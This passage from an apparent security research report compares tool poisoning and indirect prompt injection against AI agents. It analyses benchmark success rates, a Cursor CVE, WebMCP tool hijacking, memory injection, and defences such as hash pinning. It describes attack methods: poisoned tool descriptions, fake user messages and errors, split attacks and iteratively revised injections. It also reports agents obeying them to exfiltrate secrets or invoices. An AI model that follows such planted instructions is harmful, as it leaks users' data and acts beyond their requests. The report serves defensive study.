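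Security companies have reported more serious attempts. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described active abuse on live sites and catalogued 22 techniques, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. The following month, Forcepoint published ten live examples, including attempts to delete files, send $5,000 through PayPal and obtain a secret key, according to Particle News' *Researchers confirm 10 live indirect prompt injections targeting AI agents*. These companies look for threats on behalf of customers, so their examples show what attackers are trying but not how common it is. Counting pages with planted instructions also doesn't show how many agents obeyed them.

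The web scans don't cover the places best suited to a targeted attack. Common Crawl has no access to mailboxes, calendars or company documents, and Google also excluded social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. An attacker who wants a particular company's data has more reason to email an employee than to put up a web page and wait.

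## Cases that combine the two attacks

In the Cursor attack, the tool's supplier wrote the malicious text and put it in the tool's definition. In the GitHub attack, a stranger wrote it, and it arrived in a tool result. A supplier can also put malicious text in a tool result, and a stranger can get it into a tool definition, so there are four possible cases. In the table, "provider" means whoever supplies a tool that the user has added, and "outside author" means anyone else.

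| Who writes the text | In a tool definition | In a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's provider | Tool poisoning, such as the addition tool | A malicious server whose tool has a clean definition but returns instructions |
| An outside author | A web page, or a script on it, that declares tools to a browser agent | Retrieved-content injection, such as the GitHub issue |

The mixed cases help separate two sources of an attacker's power. Malicious text in a tool definition can affect the model without the tool being called (the zero-invocation property), no matter who wrote it. An attacker who operates the tool can receive stolen data in a call's arguments, even if the malicious text is somewhere else.

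### Instructions in a malicious server's results

Suppose the addition tool had an accurate description, but its server returned the hidden instructions along with the answer. C₁ would not contain the instructions. They would enter C₂ with the result, after the user asked for a sum and the model called the tool. If the user never asked for a sum, the instructions would never reach the model.

A malicious server that puts its instructions in a tool's results instead of its definition gets past any check of the definition, but it loses the zero-invocation property, so the attack works only if the tool is called. A user who read the description would find nothing wrong, and pinning it would not help because it never changes. The server could also behave well for the first ten calls and send the instructions with the eleventh. Its operator writes the whole result, whereas someone who posts a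 GitHub issue contributes one item among many. The instructions do stay in the conversation's history, so an investigator could find them as easily as the malicious issue.

The attacker still needs the agent to call the tool, and a poisoned description can see to that.

### An attack split between description and result

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, split an attack in this way against six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. The user had already connected the malicious tool and asked the agent to write a maze game, which had nothing to do with it. The tool's description induced the agent to call the tool, and the result induced it to run the attacker's command with its own command-running tool. For comparison, the researchers put the same content entirely in the description. (The MSB benchmark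 also includes mixed attacks.)

They made ten attempts with each combination of agent and model, and a 2026 revision of the paper added newer releases of both. These averages of their published rates give every combination equal weight:

| Agent releases and models | Combinations | Description only | Description and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agents, older models | 25 | 10% | 73% |
| Newer agents, older models | 14 | 11% | 62% |
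| Newer agents, newer models | 18 | 0% | 26% |

The split attack did far better in every row. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because a model uses a description mainly as documentation, while a result often contains the next step and comes at the end of the context, close to the decision. That fits the experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which a poisoned description lost influence as the conversation grew. But Xie and colleagues did not test instructions in the result alone, so their claim that the split attack outperforms "any single-channel design" goes beyond their evidence. Some of the gain may come from telling the model the same thing twice.

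The newest models averaged 26%, but their results varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the command in every attempt on Cline, Windsurf and Trae, and in 30% of attempts on Cursor. GPT-5.5 ran it in at most 20% of attempts on any agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 never ran the command on any of the four agents that offered them.

The middle row lets us compare old and new agents running the same models. With Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the attack's success rate on Cursor fell from 100% for both models to 10% and 20%, and on Claude Code from 60% and 70% to zero. On Cline and Windsurf, with five older models each, the average rose from 80% to 84%. Cursor and Claude Code had in the meantime adopted deferred tool loading, so the text meant to prompt the first call did not reach the model. Xie and colleagues call this design decisive. Their data support that for Cursor and Claude Code, although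 the new releases probably changed in other ways too. The newest Claude models also resisted the attack on Cline and Windsurf, which had not adopted deferred loading.

As in other benchmarks, an attack counted as successful if the agent made the call. The researchers did not measure what the command then did on the computer.

### Web pages that declare tools

Until recently, a website's operator could influence a visiting agent only through the page's content, which the agent received as a tool result. WebMCP, a proposed web standard that Microsoft and Google launched in August 2025, also lets the page offer the agent tools. For example, an online shop can declare a tool for applying a coupon, so the agent doesn't have to find the right box and button.

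*WebMCP*, a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, describes such a page as a kind of MCP server that runs inside the browser. The page's code registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description, usually an input schema, and a function to run. The browser adds the tool to the page's list and gives the agent the list. When the model calls the tool, the browser runs the function within the page, where the user may be logged in. The specification requires a description but sets no rules for its content.

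A page's author can therefore write tool definitions that can reach the agent when it opens the page, without persuading the user to install anything. In the notation used earlier, C₁ contains the user's request and the browser's own tools, a₁ opens the page, and the page's tool definitions can enter in C₂. According to Google's documentation for web developers (Chrome for Developers, 2026), an agent cannot know which tools a site has until it visits. The text thus arrives when the text of a malicious web page would, but as a tool definition. It can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. If the agent does call it, the page's author receives the arguments, as the operator of a malicious MCP server would.

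The tools belong to the page, not to the user's configuration, so a new conversation starts without them unless the agent visits the page again.

Google's advice for developers of browser agents, also on Chrome for Developers, separates "malicious manifests", in which a site hides instructions in its own tool definitions, from "contaminated outputs", in which an honest site's tool returns text someone else wrote, such as a user's comment. In his Microsoft slides, *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Victor Huang (2025) equates the attack through descriptions with tool poisoning. He adds that a website can misuse its own tools' output, so one page can fall into both cells in the outside author's row once the agent is using its tools.

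Someone who only leaves a comment on a page cannot declare a tool. A frame embedded from another site cannot do so by default either, because it needs explicit permission, according to Chrome for Developers. But a script loaded from an outside supplier, such as an advertising company, runs as part of the page and can register tools under the page's name.

According to Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP*, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex were the only mainstream agents with built-in WebMCP support in October 2026, and support in Chrome and Edge was still experimental. Sites are adopting it faster, since every Shopify shop has had it on by default since August. WebDX Community Group's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser features, lists a negative position from at least one browser vendor, so WebMCP may never work in every browser.

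### Testing poisoned tools on web pages

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what a malicious script could do on an otherwise legitimate page. They gave agents four tasks: saving an article on AI safety to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report to management, checking out an online shopping cart with a coupon, and updating a graphics driver. The script either added its own tool to the page or replaced one of the page's tools. A run counted as a success if the agent called the malicious tool and the tool sent task data to the attacker's address. In this setup, every call to the malicious tool sent the data.

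The table gives success rates for all ten attack conditions, averaged over the four tasks.

| What the script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered a tool under a genuine tool's name before the page did | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removed a genuine tool and took over its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% |
| Combined a directive description with another technique | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% |
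| Used a description presenting the tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% |
| Gave the tool a plausible business name | 55% | 50% | 12% | 39% |
| Placed the instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% |
| Added labels marking the tool as compulsory | 18% | 0% | 32% | 17% |
| Presented the tool as preparation for a genuine one | 8% | 30% | 0% | 13% |
| Marked the tool as read-only | 10% | 8% | 0% | 6% |
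| Used a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two most successful attacks involve no prompt injection. The agent chose the right tool name, but the attacker controlled the tool with that name, so a model that ignored every malicious instruction would still have called it. Agents completed the user's task in only 17% to 18% of runs under these attacks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to their simple fake tools and expect that better ones would return believable results.

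The description attack, at 59%, is tool poisoning as this report uses the term. It was also harder to notice, because the agent still completed the user's task in 81% of runs. The attack worked only if the agent called the malicious tool, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a page's tool definition can influence an agent that never calls the tool.

The 39% rate for the tool with a plausible name is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues write that this attack used no description injection, but the description in their example mildly warns of what may go wrong if the agent skips the tool. If the runs used that text, the name alone did not produce the 39%. The neutral tool's rate of zero still suggests that agents don't call an unfamiliar tool for no reason.

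The rates also depend heavily on the setup. In a follow-up test with a single task and one fixed tool name, the description alone succeeded in 93% of runs, and the read-only mark alone in 87%, compared with 6% in the main test. The tool's name in the follow-up sounded like part of a company's procedures, and the neutral comparison tool had a different name, so the researchers could not cleanly separate the effect of the mark from that of the name.

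The timing of the tool's addition also made a large difference. The description attack succeeded in 82% of runs if the script added the tool before any sensitive data was in the context, 62% if it did so afterwards, and 28% if it waited until just before the final step. A definition added late is closer to the model's next decision, but less of the task is left to redirect, and the agent may already have settled on a plan.

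Lee and colleagues used a software imitation of WebMCP and an agent running outside the browser, so Chrome's own version may behave differently. It is also unclear how much the attacker gains from a poisoned tool, since a malicious script can usually read the page without an agent's help, just as the local addition server could probably have read the user's files itself. A poisoned tool helps the attacker most when the agent brings private data from elsewhere, such as the user's email.

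### Text that an agent saves to memory

A malicious page normally loses its influence when the conversation ends. But if the agent has a long-term memory, where it saves notes for later conversations, the page may get it to save the malicious instructions, which can then return without the page. Xie and colleagues list this attack, memory injection, as a form of indirect prompt injection. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan and colleagues, 2025), their example, demonstrates it on "web3" agents, which work with blockchain services.

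Like a poisoned tool definition, the saved text can be in the context at the start of a later conversation, before the agent has fetched anything. However, it is not among the tool definitions and does not come with a tool that receives data. If the host searches the memory and loads only relevant notes, the text behaves more like a deferred definition, returning only when a task seems to call for it.

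This persistence helps the attacker less than it may seem, because the agent has to obey once to save the note and again to act on it. Suppose an agent reads the page in the first of 20 conversations and has an independent 20% chance of obeying each time it receives a malicious instruction. A page that asks for a secret straight away gets it with a probability of 20%. A page that asks the agent to save a note, which then asks for the secret in each of the 19 later conversations, succeeds at least once with a probability of

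0.2 × (1 − 0.8¹⁹) ≈ 19.7%

The two chances of at least one success are almost the same. The note works better if saving it looks harmless and the agent is more willing to do it. With a 50% chance of saving, the chance of at least one success is about 49%. The note also works better when the harm repeats, such as a fee on every payment. The expected number of successes is then 0.2 × 19 × 0.2 = 0.76, compared with 0.2 for a page that acts once. A saved note can also take effect in a later conversation that contains something worth stealing, which the first conversation may not.

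### An injection that adds a server

An injection can go further and change the agent's settings. In July 2025, Aim Labs, part of the company that discovered EchoLeak, reported a flaw to Cursor that made this possible. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the demonstration, in which the user had connected Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack through an ordinary MCP server. An attacker posted a message in a public channel, and when the agent read it, the message led the agent to add an entry to Cursor's list of MCP servers. Cursor started newly listed servers immediately. According to Abu, it did so even if the user rejected the edit, because the edit was already on disk.

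The flaw's public record, the CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-54135, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. The record's account is somewhat narrower. Cursor asked for approval before the agent edited an existing settings file of this type, but not before it created one, so the attack needed a project that did not yet have the file. According to Abu, version 1.3 fixed the flaw, but the record lists 1.3.9 as the fix. An assessment attached to the record in August 2025 listed exploitation as "none".

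The attacker started with only the ability to post a message, as is common in retrieved-content injection, and ended with an entry in the user's configuration, which a tool poisoner normally gets by persuading the user to install something. The entry would remain after the conversation ended, even if the Slack message were deleted. If it pointed to a remote server, the attacker could supply poisoned definitions to later sessions, change them at will, and receive the arguments of any calls.

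In Aim Labs' demonstration, the entry only ran a command that created an empty file, and no tool description was involved. An entry for a local server can run any command with the user's permissions, so an attacker who can add one would have little need for a poisoned description. The description would matter more if a host allowed the agent to add only remote servers, which cannot run commands on the user's machine and have to work through the model.

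## How often each attack succeeds

The cleanest comparison of the two attacks would give one model the same harmful instruction once in a tool definition and once in a retrieved document, and change nothing else. *MCP Security Bench* (MSB) comes fairly close. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on the same ten models with the same harmful goals. The average success rates were almost identical, at 20.21% for instructions in tool descriptions and 20.00% for instructions in retrieved files. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because individual models differed greatly and several hardly ever opened the files.

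### Ten models, both channels

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent an ordinary request, such as finding a museum's opening hours, and real tools that ran when called. The attacker had five goals: writing a remote-access key into a file, copying a phone number to another file, changing the phone number, stopping a running program, and saving a list of the agent's tools. After each run, the researchers checked whether the file had changed or the program had stopped. This is stricter than counting every harmful call as a success, even if it failed.

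The researchers put the instruction in a tool's description, in a file that an honest tool read, or in the reply of a malicious tool with a clean definition. That reply was disguised as a message from the user or an error. The table shows success rates for five of the ten models. The fourth column gives the share of the file tests in which the agent used the tools it needed for the user's task.

| Model | Instruction in a description | Instruction in a retrieved file | Agent used the needed tools in the file test | Fake user message in a tool's reply |
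|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.89% | 40% | 80% | 46.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.46% | 0% | 10% | 7.54% |
| GPT-5 | 48.85% | 30% | 75% | 0.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.36% | 75% | 100% | 65.57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.62% | 40% | 55% | 91.80% |
| Average of all ten | 20.21% | 20.00% | 36.50% | 45.69% |

The file tests also had few runs, probably 20 per model, since all their success rates are multiples of 5% and the benchmark has four information-retrieval tasks and five applicable goals. The success rates for the description tests fit about 305 runs per model, or 61 tasks with five goals each. The same calculation for all twelve attack types gives about 2,025 runs, close to the 2,000 the paper reports.

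The attack succeeded in six of GPT-5's 20 runs (30%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. That range includes GPT-5's 48.85% rate for descriptions, so the benchmark does not show that it is more vulnerable to one attack than the other. DeepSeek-V3.1's 15 successes in 20 runs are clearly more than its 18.36% rate for descriptions would produce. Confidence intervals from these runs are probably too narrow, because the 20 runs reuse the same four user tasks.

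Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0% is weak evidence that it resists the attack. It used the needed tools in only two of its 20 runs, so it probably didn't receive the malicious text in most of the others. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B never used the needed tools, and Llama 3.1 70B did so once. All five models score 0% for retrieved files, mostly because of poor tool use rather than resistance.

The earlier calculation for malicious pages separated the chance r that the agent reads the text from the chance a that it then obeys. In the file tests, the ten models used the needed tools in 73 of 200 runs, and the attack succeeded in 40. If every success came from one of those 73 runs, then r is 36.5% and a is about 55%:

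0.365 × 0.548 ≈ 0.20

This benchmark always puts the poisoned description in the context, so the 20.21% needs no such correction. Part of the difference between 55% and 20% comes from the models involved, because five models account for 70 of the 73 runs. Those five obeyed a poisoned description in 27.8% of runs on average, and instructions in a file they had evidently read in about 57%. Text in a file was therefore about twice as likely to succeed once it reached the model, although this estimate depends on four tasks.

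### The wording changed with the channel

Zhang and colleagues kept the attacker's goals constant but wrote a different pretext for each place. In a tool's description, they put a note, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's own. In the museum file, they used an emphatic notice that presented the same kind of task as a condition of getting the opening hours. In the fake user message, they wrote that the earlier task was finished and that a more urgent one had come up. A difference between two columns of the table could therefore come from the position, the pretext or both.

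How often GPT-5 obeyed an injected instruction depended heavily on the pretext. The museum notice and the fake user message both reached it in tool results, but it obeyed the notice in 30% of runs and the fake message in one run out of about 305. It obeyed the fake error in 1.31% of runs. One likely reason is that the notice was surrounded by genuine information about the museum, whereas the fake message and the fake error replaced the tool's whole answer. It is easy to distrust a tool that returns a new request from the user when the user asked it for a medical paper.

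The fake user message is also the closest match for the poisoned description, because both claim to be from the user and both had about 305 runs per model. GPT-5 obeyed the description about 149 times and the message once, while GPT-4o-mini obeyed the description about 8 times and the message about 280 times. Neither channel is therefore more dangerous for both models.

The benchmark also tests attacks that put the instruction in both the description and the reply. These succeeded 56.07% of the time when the reply impersonated the user and 52.86% when it was a fake error. A model with two chances to obey will obey more often even if neither affects the other. Combining each model's two rates as independent chances gives averages of 60.4% and 51.9%, close to the measured rates. The gain is therefore about what repetition alone would produce, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the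 channels reinforce each other. Repetition may also explain part of the split attack's advantage on coding agents.

The most successful single attack was the out-of-scope parameter, which contains no instruction. Agents supplied the name of their language model 76.5% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 98.75% of the time. A model's name is hardly a secret, and an agent might be less willing to supply a password, so this rate is better evidence of how readily agents fill in parameters than of how easily attackers can steal sensitive data.

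### Payloads moved from results to descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning on a larger scale. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, used language models to write poisoned tools for each server, and checked the poisoned tools by hand. Each test placed one poisoned tool in the context beside the server's legitimate ones and gave the agent a harmless request. An attack counted as a success if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The researchers recorded the model's calls but not their effects, so this is a looser measure than MSB's.

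Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and most often against o1-mini, at 72.8%. Attacks meant to change a detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, had the highest success rate of any type, at 46.7%. Attacks meant to make the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, but its counts for these attack types add up to 1,497, so the exact size of the benchmark is unclear.

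Li and colleagues rely on a smaller experiment in the same paper when they call tool poisoning a more challenging threat class. Wang and colleagues took payloads from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injection through retrieved content such as product reviews returned by a tool, and put them in tool descriptions. They tested the payloads on one model, Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and the payloads almost never worked.

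| Payload, tested on Qwen3-8B | In a tool description, with reasoning | In a tool description, without reasoning | In a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for descriptions | 41.8% | 14.0% | Not reported |
| Written for tool results | 0.1% | 0.0% | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues say the moved payloads lost their effect, but they don't report how well those payloads worked on Qwen3-8B in their original position, so that column is empty. They also didn't move any payloads the other way. The experiment shows that the moved payloads failed in tool descriptions and that payloads written for descriptions did much better there, but it doesn't measure which channel is harder to attack.

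The paper offers two explanations. The first is that a good poisoned description specifies when to act, what to do and why, whereas InjecAgent's payloads specify only the action. An instruction to send somebody a file makes some sense as the latest message in a conversation, but in a list of tools it is unclear when the instruction applies. The second is that a tool result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one entry among many.

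Some evidence supports the first explanation. The purpose-written descriptions were in the same unfavourable position, yet they succeeded in up to 41.8% of cases on this model. Adding emphatic labels raised the average success rate by only 2.0 percentage points, and adding an order to ignore earlier instructions raised it by only 2.6. This suggests that the moved payloads gave the model no reason to act at a particular moment, and that emphasis would not have made them succeed.

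Position probably mattered too, at least for Qwen3-8B. In MSB, the model obeyed a poisoned description in 1.03% of runs, although the researchers had written the text for that position, and obeyed the fake user message in 68.62%. An effect of position would also fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that a description lost influence as the conversation grew. But GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern in MSB, so the result for Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, does not hold for models in general.

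### The same description in seven host applications

The benchmarks above mostly vary the model, but *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) held the model fixed and varied the host application. It mainly studied malicious code in tool updates and used a poisoned description as a comparison. In that comparison, the user had approved a harmless tool that tidied Markdown text, and an update then added instructions to the tool's description telling the model to make another tool call. This is a rug pull. The agent had a legitimate reason to use the poisoned tool, so the test doesn't measure the zero-invocation property.

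The attacker had three goals: sending a fake credential to a test server, placing an order through a test service and overwriting a research note with particular text. Seven hosts ran the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 100 planned tasks for each goal. The researchers confirmed successes by checking the contents of the server, service or file rather than relying on the model's account of what it had done.

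| Host application | Credential sent | Order placed | Note overwritten as specified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 97% | 23% | 73.3% |
| Pi | 0% | 20% | 38% | 19.3% |
| Codex CLI | 40% | 0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 20% | 0% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Goose | 20% | 0% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Gemini CLI | 26% | 0% | 0% | 8.7% |
| OpenCode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 29.4% | 16.7% | 14.4% | 20.2% |

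The overall rate of 20.2% across the 21 combinations happens to be close to the MSB averages, but it describes none of the hosts well. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none. Without Claude Code, the average would be 11.3%. Kan and colleagues checked that in both hosts the model had received the poisoned description and the tools it needed. They suggest that each host's prompts and way of organising work affect whether the model treats the added instruction as a normal part of using the tool.

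That explanation is plausible, but the model mattered too. On the credential goal, Claude Code's rate was 100% with GLM-5.3-Flash and 49% with Qwen-3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it was 29% with reasoning off and zero with reasoning on. OpenCode's rate was zero in all four settings. The DeepSeek result differs from the one in MCPTox, where reasoning made the Qwen3 models easier to divert. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Claude Code running the newest Claude models resisted every attempt, so the 297 calls are weak evidence about Claude Code as most people use it.

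The averages also do not show how the successes were distributed. In six of the 21 combinations, the mean and spread are possible only if the attack succeeded in every task of some rounds and in no task of the others. For example, Goose's 20% on the credential goal came from one round with 20 successes and four rounds with none. Kan and colleagues do not explain what differed between the rounds. The 20 tasks in a round were far from independent, so the 100 planned tasks provide much less information than 100 independent tasks would. This clustering is similar to the earlier case in which some agents always obey and others never do, though here it occurred with a single model and host.

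Shaikh and Montaruli found much less variation between hosts. Nine of their 12 frameworks had success rates between 23% and 26%, differences that could be due to chance (p = 0.91), while rates for individual models varied enormously. Most of their frameworks are toolkits for building agents and pass tool descriptions to the model unchanged, whereas the hosts in the update study are finished coding agents with extensive prompts of their own. The choice of host probably matters more for finished products, but the update study relied mainly on one model, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

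Kan and colleagues also submitted the poisoned version for review before its first use, instead of introducing it as an update after the reviewer had seen only the harmless tool. The reviewer, a Cisco scanner that used GLM-5.3-Flash to compare a tool's code with its description, withheld the poisoned tool in 95 of 105 rounds. The attack succeeded in 60 of the 200 tasks in the remaining ten rounds, so its overall success rate fell from 20.2% to 2.9%. The researchers added this review for the experiment, and none of the hosts performs it by default.

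An attacker who controls a tool's updates has a far more reliable method, which is to put the harmful action in the tool's code, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. When Kan and colleagues tested this, it succeeded in nearly 100% of tasks in every host, because the model only had to call the tool as usual.

### What counts as a success

In the note-overwriting test, the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. With the poisoned description, agents changed the research note in 42.4% of tasks but wrote the attacker's specified text in only 14.4%. In most of the other cases, they overwrote the note with the tidied-up Markdown. The user would have lost the note either way, so 42.4% is the more relevant rate for a victim, and 14.4% is the right one for an attacker who needs exact content.

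Shaikh and Montaruli sort their 2,113 successful attacks by strength of evidence. In 64.9% of them, the only evidence was a call to the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, a request also reached the attacker's test server, and in the remaining 12.1%, the server received the secret. Confirmed thefts occurred in about 2.8% of all completed runs, compared with an overall success rate of 22.9%. Some of the gap exists because several of the attacks did not try to steal a secret.

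The 22.9% also combines results from several attack channels. Of the study's 45 scenarios, 26 put the malicious text in a tool description, and others put it in parameter schemas, tool responses or notifications. The overall rate is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure tool poisoning separately from other attacks by a malicious server.

MCPTox understates the attacker's influence in the same way as the later tests built on its cases. Its success rate leaves out cases in which the agent called the poisoned tool directly, which made up 18.9% of the failures. Every model explicitly refused less than 3% of the time, so a failed attack usually means that the model ignored the text or acted on it in some other way.

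### Fixed texts and revised texts

Newer models resist most published retrieved-content attacks, at least in their original form. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web content, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. The researchers then revised each injection after a failure, making up to 64 attempts per task and stopping at the first success.

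| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.05% | 0.49% |
| Best of up to 64 attempts | 30.66% | 65.23% |
| Goal: change the agent's answer | 40.57% | 81.43% |
| Goal: change something in an application | 7.90% | 28.52% |

The last two rows also refer to the revised attacks. These attacks had success rates of 78.81% to 95.41% against the other five agents. In 284 tasks, more than a quarter of the total, the attack eventually succeeded against all seven agents.

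Some of this rise comes from repeated attempts. If every attempt on GPT-5.5 had the same independent 0.49% chance of success, 64 attempts would succeed at least once in about 27% of tasks. Any differences between tasks would lower that figure, so it is the most that repetition alone could achieve. The measured rate is 65.23%, so the revisions must also have helped. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 73%, well above the measured 30.66%, so repetition could in principle account for the entire rise.

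The 64 attempts also favour an attacker who can run a copy of the target agent, because they can test and revise a page in private before publishing it. An attacker who sends one email to an employee whose assistant they have never seen is likely to succeed at closer to the original rates. The publisher of a malicious server can also practise in private, and Li and colleagues showed that automated revision made poisoned descriptions more successful too. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, though, so their rates can't be fairly compared with those for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

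Changing an answer is enough to promote a product, but theft and sabotage usually require the agent to act. For actions, Sonnet 5's rate after revision was 7.90%, about a quarter of its overall rate. Most of the tool-poisoning experiments count only actions, so the rates for actions are the fairer comparison.

### Does training on tool results explain the differences?

A common explanation for the mixed results is that developers have trained models to distrust instructions in tool results but not in tool descriptions. Anthropic tells developers that Claude is trained to be sceptical of instructions in tool results, and it doesn't list tool definitions among third-party content, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, only models with such training should resist hostile results much better than hostile descriptions.

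The MSB results partly match. The fake user message succeeded 91.80% of the time against GPT-4o-mini but only 0.33% against GPT-5, which looks like the result of deliberate training. The success of poisoned descriptions rose from 2.62% to 48.85%, and training on tool results alone wouldn't cause that. GPT-5's greater ability may explain some of the rise, since a model has to carry out several steps correctly to do what the attacker wants. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 to give more weight to developer-level text, where its interface places tool definitions. That would make attacks through tool results less successful and poisoned descriptions more successful.

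Other models fit this explanation less well. Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed a fake error in a tool's reply in 65.90% of runs, almost as often as a poisoned description (66.89%), so any scepticism it had about tool results did not extend to fake errors. GPT-5's 30% for the museum file is a similar exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates of 52.46% for descriptions and 7.54% for the fake user message support the explanation less than they appear to, because the model called the tools it needed in only 36.25% of the runs that tested the extra parameter. It may often have avoided the fake message by never calling the tool that returned it.

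Among 2026 models, GPT-5.5 fits the explanation best. Unmodified published web injections almost never worked on it, while the two attacks through descriptions in *COPEX* succeeded in most of its main runs. However, the tests used different tasks and goals, and *COPEX* counts unnecessary tool calls as a success, which is a much milder failure than leaking a secret. Lee and colleagues also found that a directive tool description on a web page succeeded about as often with GPT-5.4 (78%) as with the older GPT-4o (72%), but less often with Claude Opus 4.6 (38%) than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (75%).

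Recent Claude models show that the gap is not inevitable. In Shaikh and Montaruli's study, Claude Sonnet 5 fell for ten attacks in at most 540 runs. This is roughly 2%, close to the 2.05% for web injections in their original wording. Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 runs. It often cited the poisoned description when it refused, so it recognised hostile text in a place where instructions are normal. Anthropic may have trained these models on poisoned descriptions, or training on tool results may have carried over to tool descriptions. The models may also have learned to recognise only the published techniques that the study used.

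A model that has learned to distrust any third-party text should resist an unfamiliar description, but one that has only seen the published examples may not. Researchers could tell these cases apart by revising descriptions against the newest models, as *BrowseSafe++* revised web pages, and running the same revised text in both positions. On web pages, revision raised the attack success rate against GPT-5.5 from 0.49% to 65.23%.

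## Which defences stop which attack

Both attacks do damage only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model obeys it, and the agent's tools can then cause the harm. Let r be the chance that the model receives the text in a session, a the chance that it obeys, and c the chance that obeying leads to harm. Then:

risk per session = r × a × c

Most defences lower r or a for only one of the attacks, but limits on the agent's powers lower c, so they help against both. In the illustrative values used earlier, a is 0.2, a poisoned definition loads in every session, and the agent reads a malicious page in 5% of sessions. The risk is therefore 0.2c for the definition and 0.01c for the page. A review that catches nine in ten poisoned definitions lowers the definition's risk to 0.02c and leaves the page's risk unchanged, while halving c halves both.

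### Reviewing and pinning definitions

A tool definition is short and an honest publisher seldom changes it, so a person can read it once and a program can check that it stays the same. When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does:

h₀ = H(name, description, schema)

The host recomputes the hash each time it fetches the tool list. If the result equals h₀, the host passes the definition to the model. Otherwise it withholds the new version until the user approves it. The hash must cover every field the model receives, including each parameter's description, and the host must also treat a newly listed tool as a change.

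Pinning stops a rug pull carried out through a tool's description, because the new text can't reach the model without new approval. It would not have stopped the addition tool in Cursor, which was malicious from the start. That case called for a review of the full text before first use, which stopped most of the attacks in the tool-update study.

A stored hash of the definition also misses malicious code. The update that made postmark-mcp malicious added one line of code and no instructions for the model, so the hash would have matched. Users could have protected themselves by also pinning the package version, but they can't do this for a remote server, because its code runs on the operator's machine.

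Neither measure helps against the GitHub issue. The GitHub server's definitions were accurate and unchanged, and the issue had no approved version to compare it with. The owner asked the agent to read the issues to find out what was in them.

Pinning mainly inconveniences honest publishers and their users. A withheld update may contain a correction, and if the server has changed a tool's parameters, calls that follow the old schema may fail. A user with 50 tools whose definitions each change four times a year would have to renew 200 approvals a year, close to one per working day, almost all for harmless changes. Many people would stop reading the changes before approving them. A company can appoint one reviewer for everybody, but then every update waits for that person.

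The protocol does not require any of this, and the list of changes in its July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) does not mention signing definitions or renewing approval. The caching period in that release is no substitute, because the client accepts whatever the server sends once the period ends.

Huang and colleagues recommend signing definitions and requiring a server to register a tool again to change its metadata. A signature shows who published a text and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that the text is harmless, since a malicious publisher can sign too. They also propose rejecting definitions with unexpected fields and write that this prevents metadata injection, but the addition tool's instructions were in its description, a field every tool is expected to have.

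### Microsoft's advice on changed descriptions

In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) published guidance built around a finance team's agent. The agent can use a list of approved suppliers, an email account and an outside server that checks bank details on invoices. The team's service owner approves the server without a separate security review. Later a developer changes the description of the server's tool but not its name or the summary that users see. The new description includes instructions for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends out the invoice data with its call.

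Microsoft mainly recommends that companies treat a tool description as a system prompt and review changes to it just as strictly. It also advises them to keep a list of approved publishers, turn off the setting that allows all of a server's tools, inspect the parameters of outgoing calls, and require a person's approval for high-impact actions.

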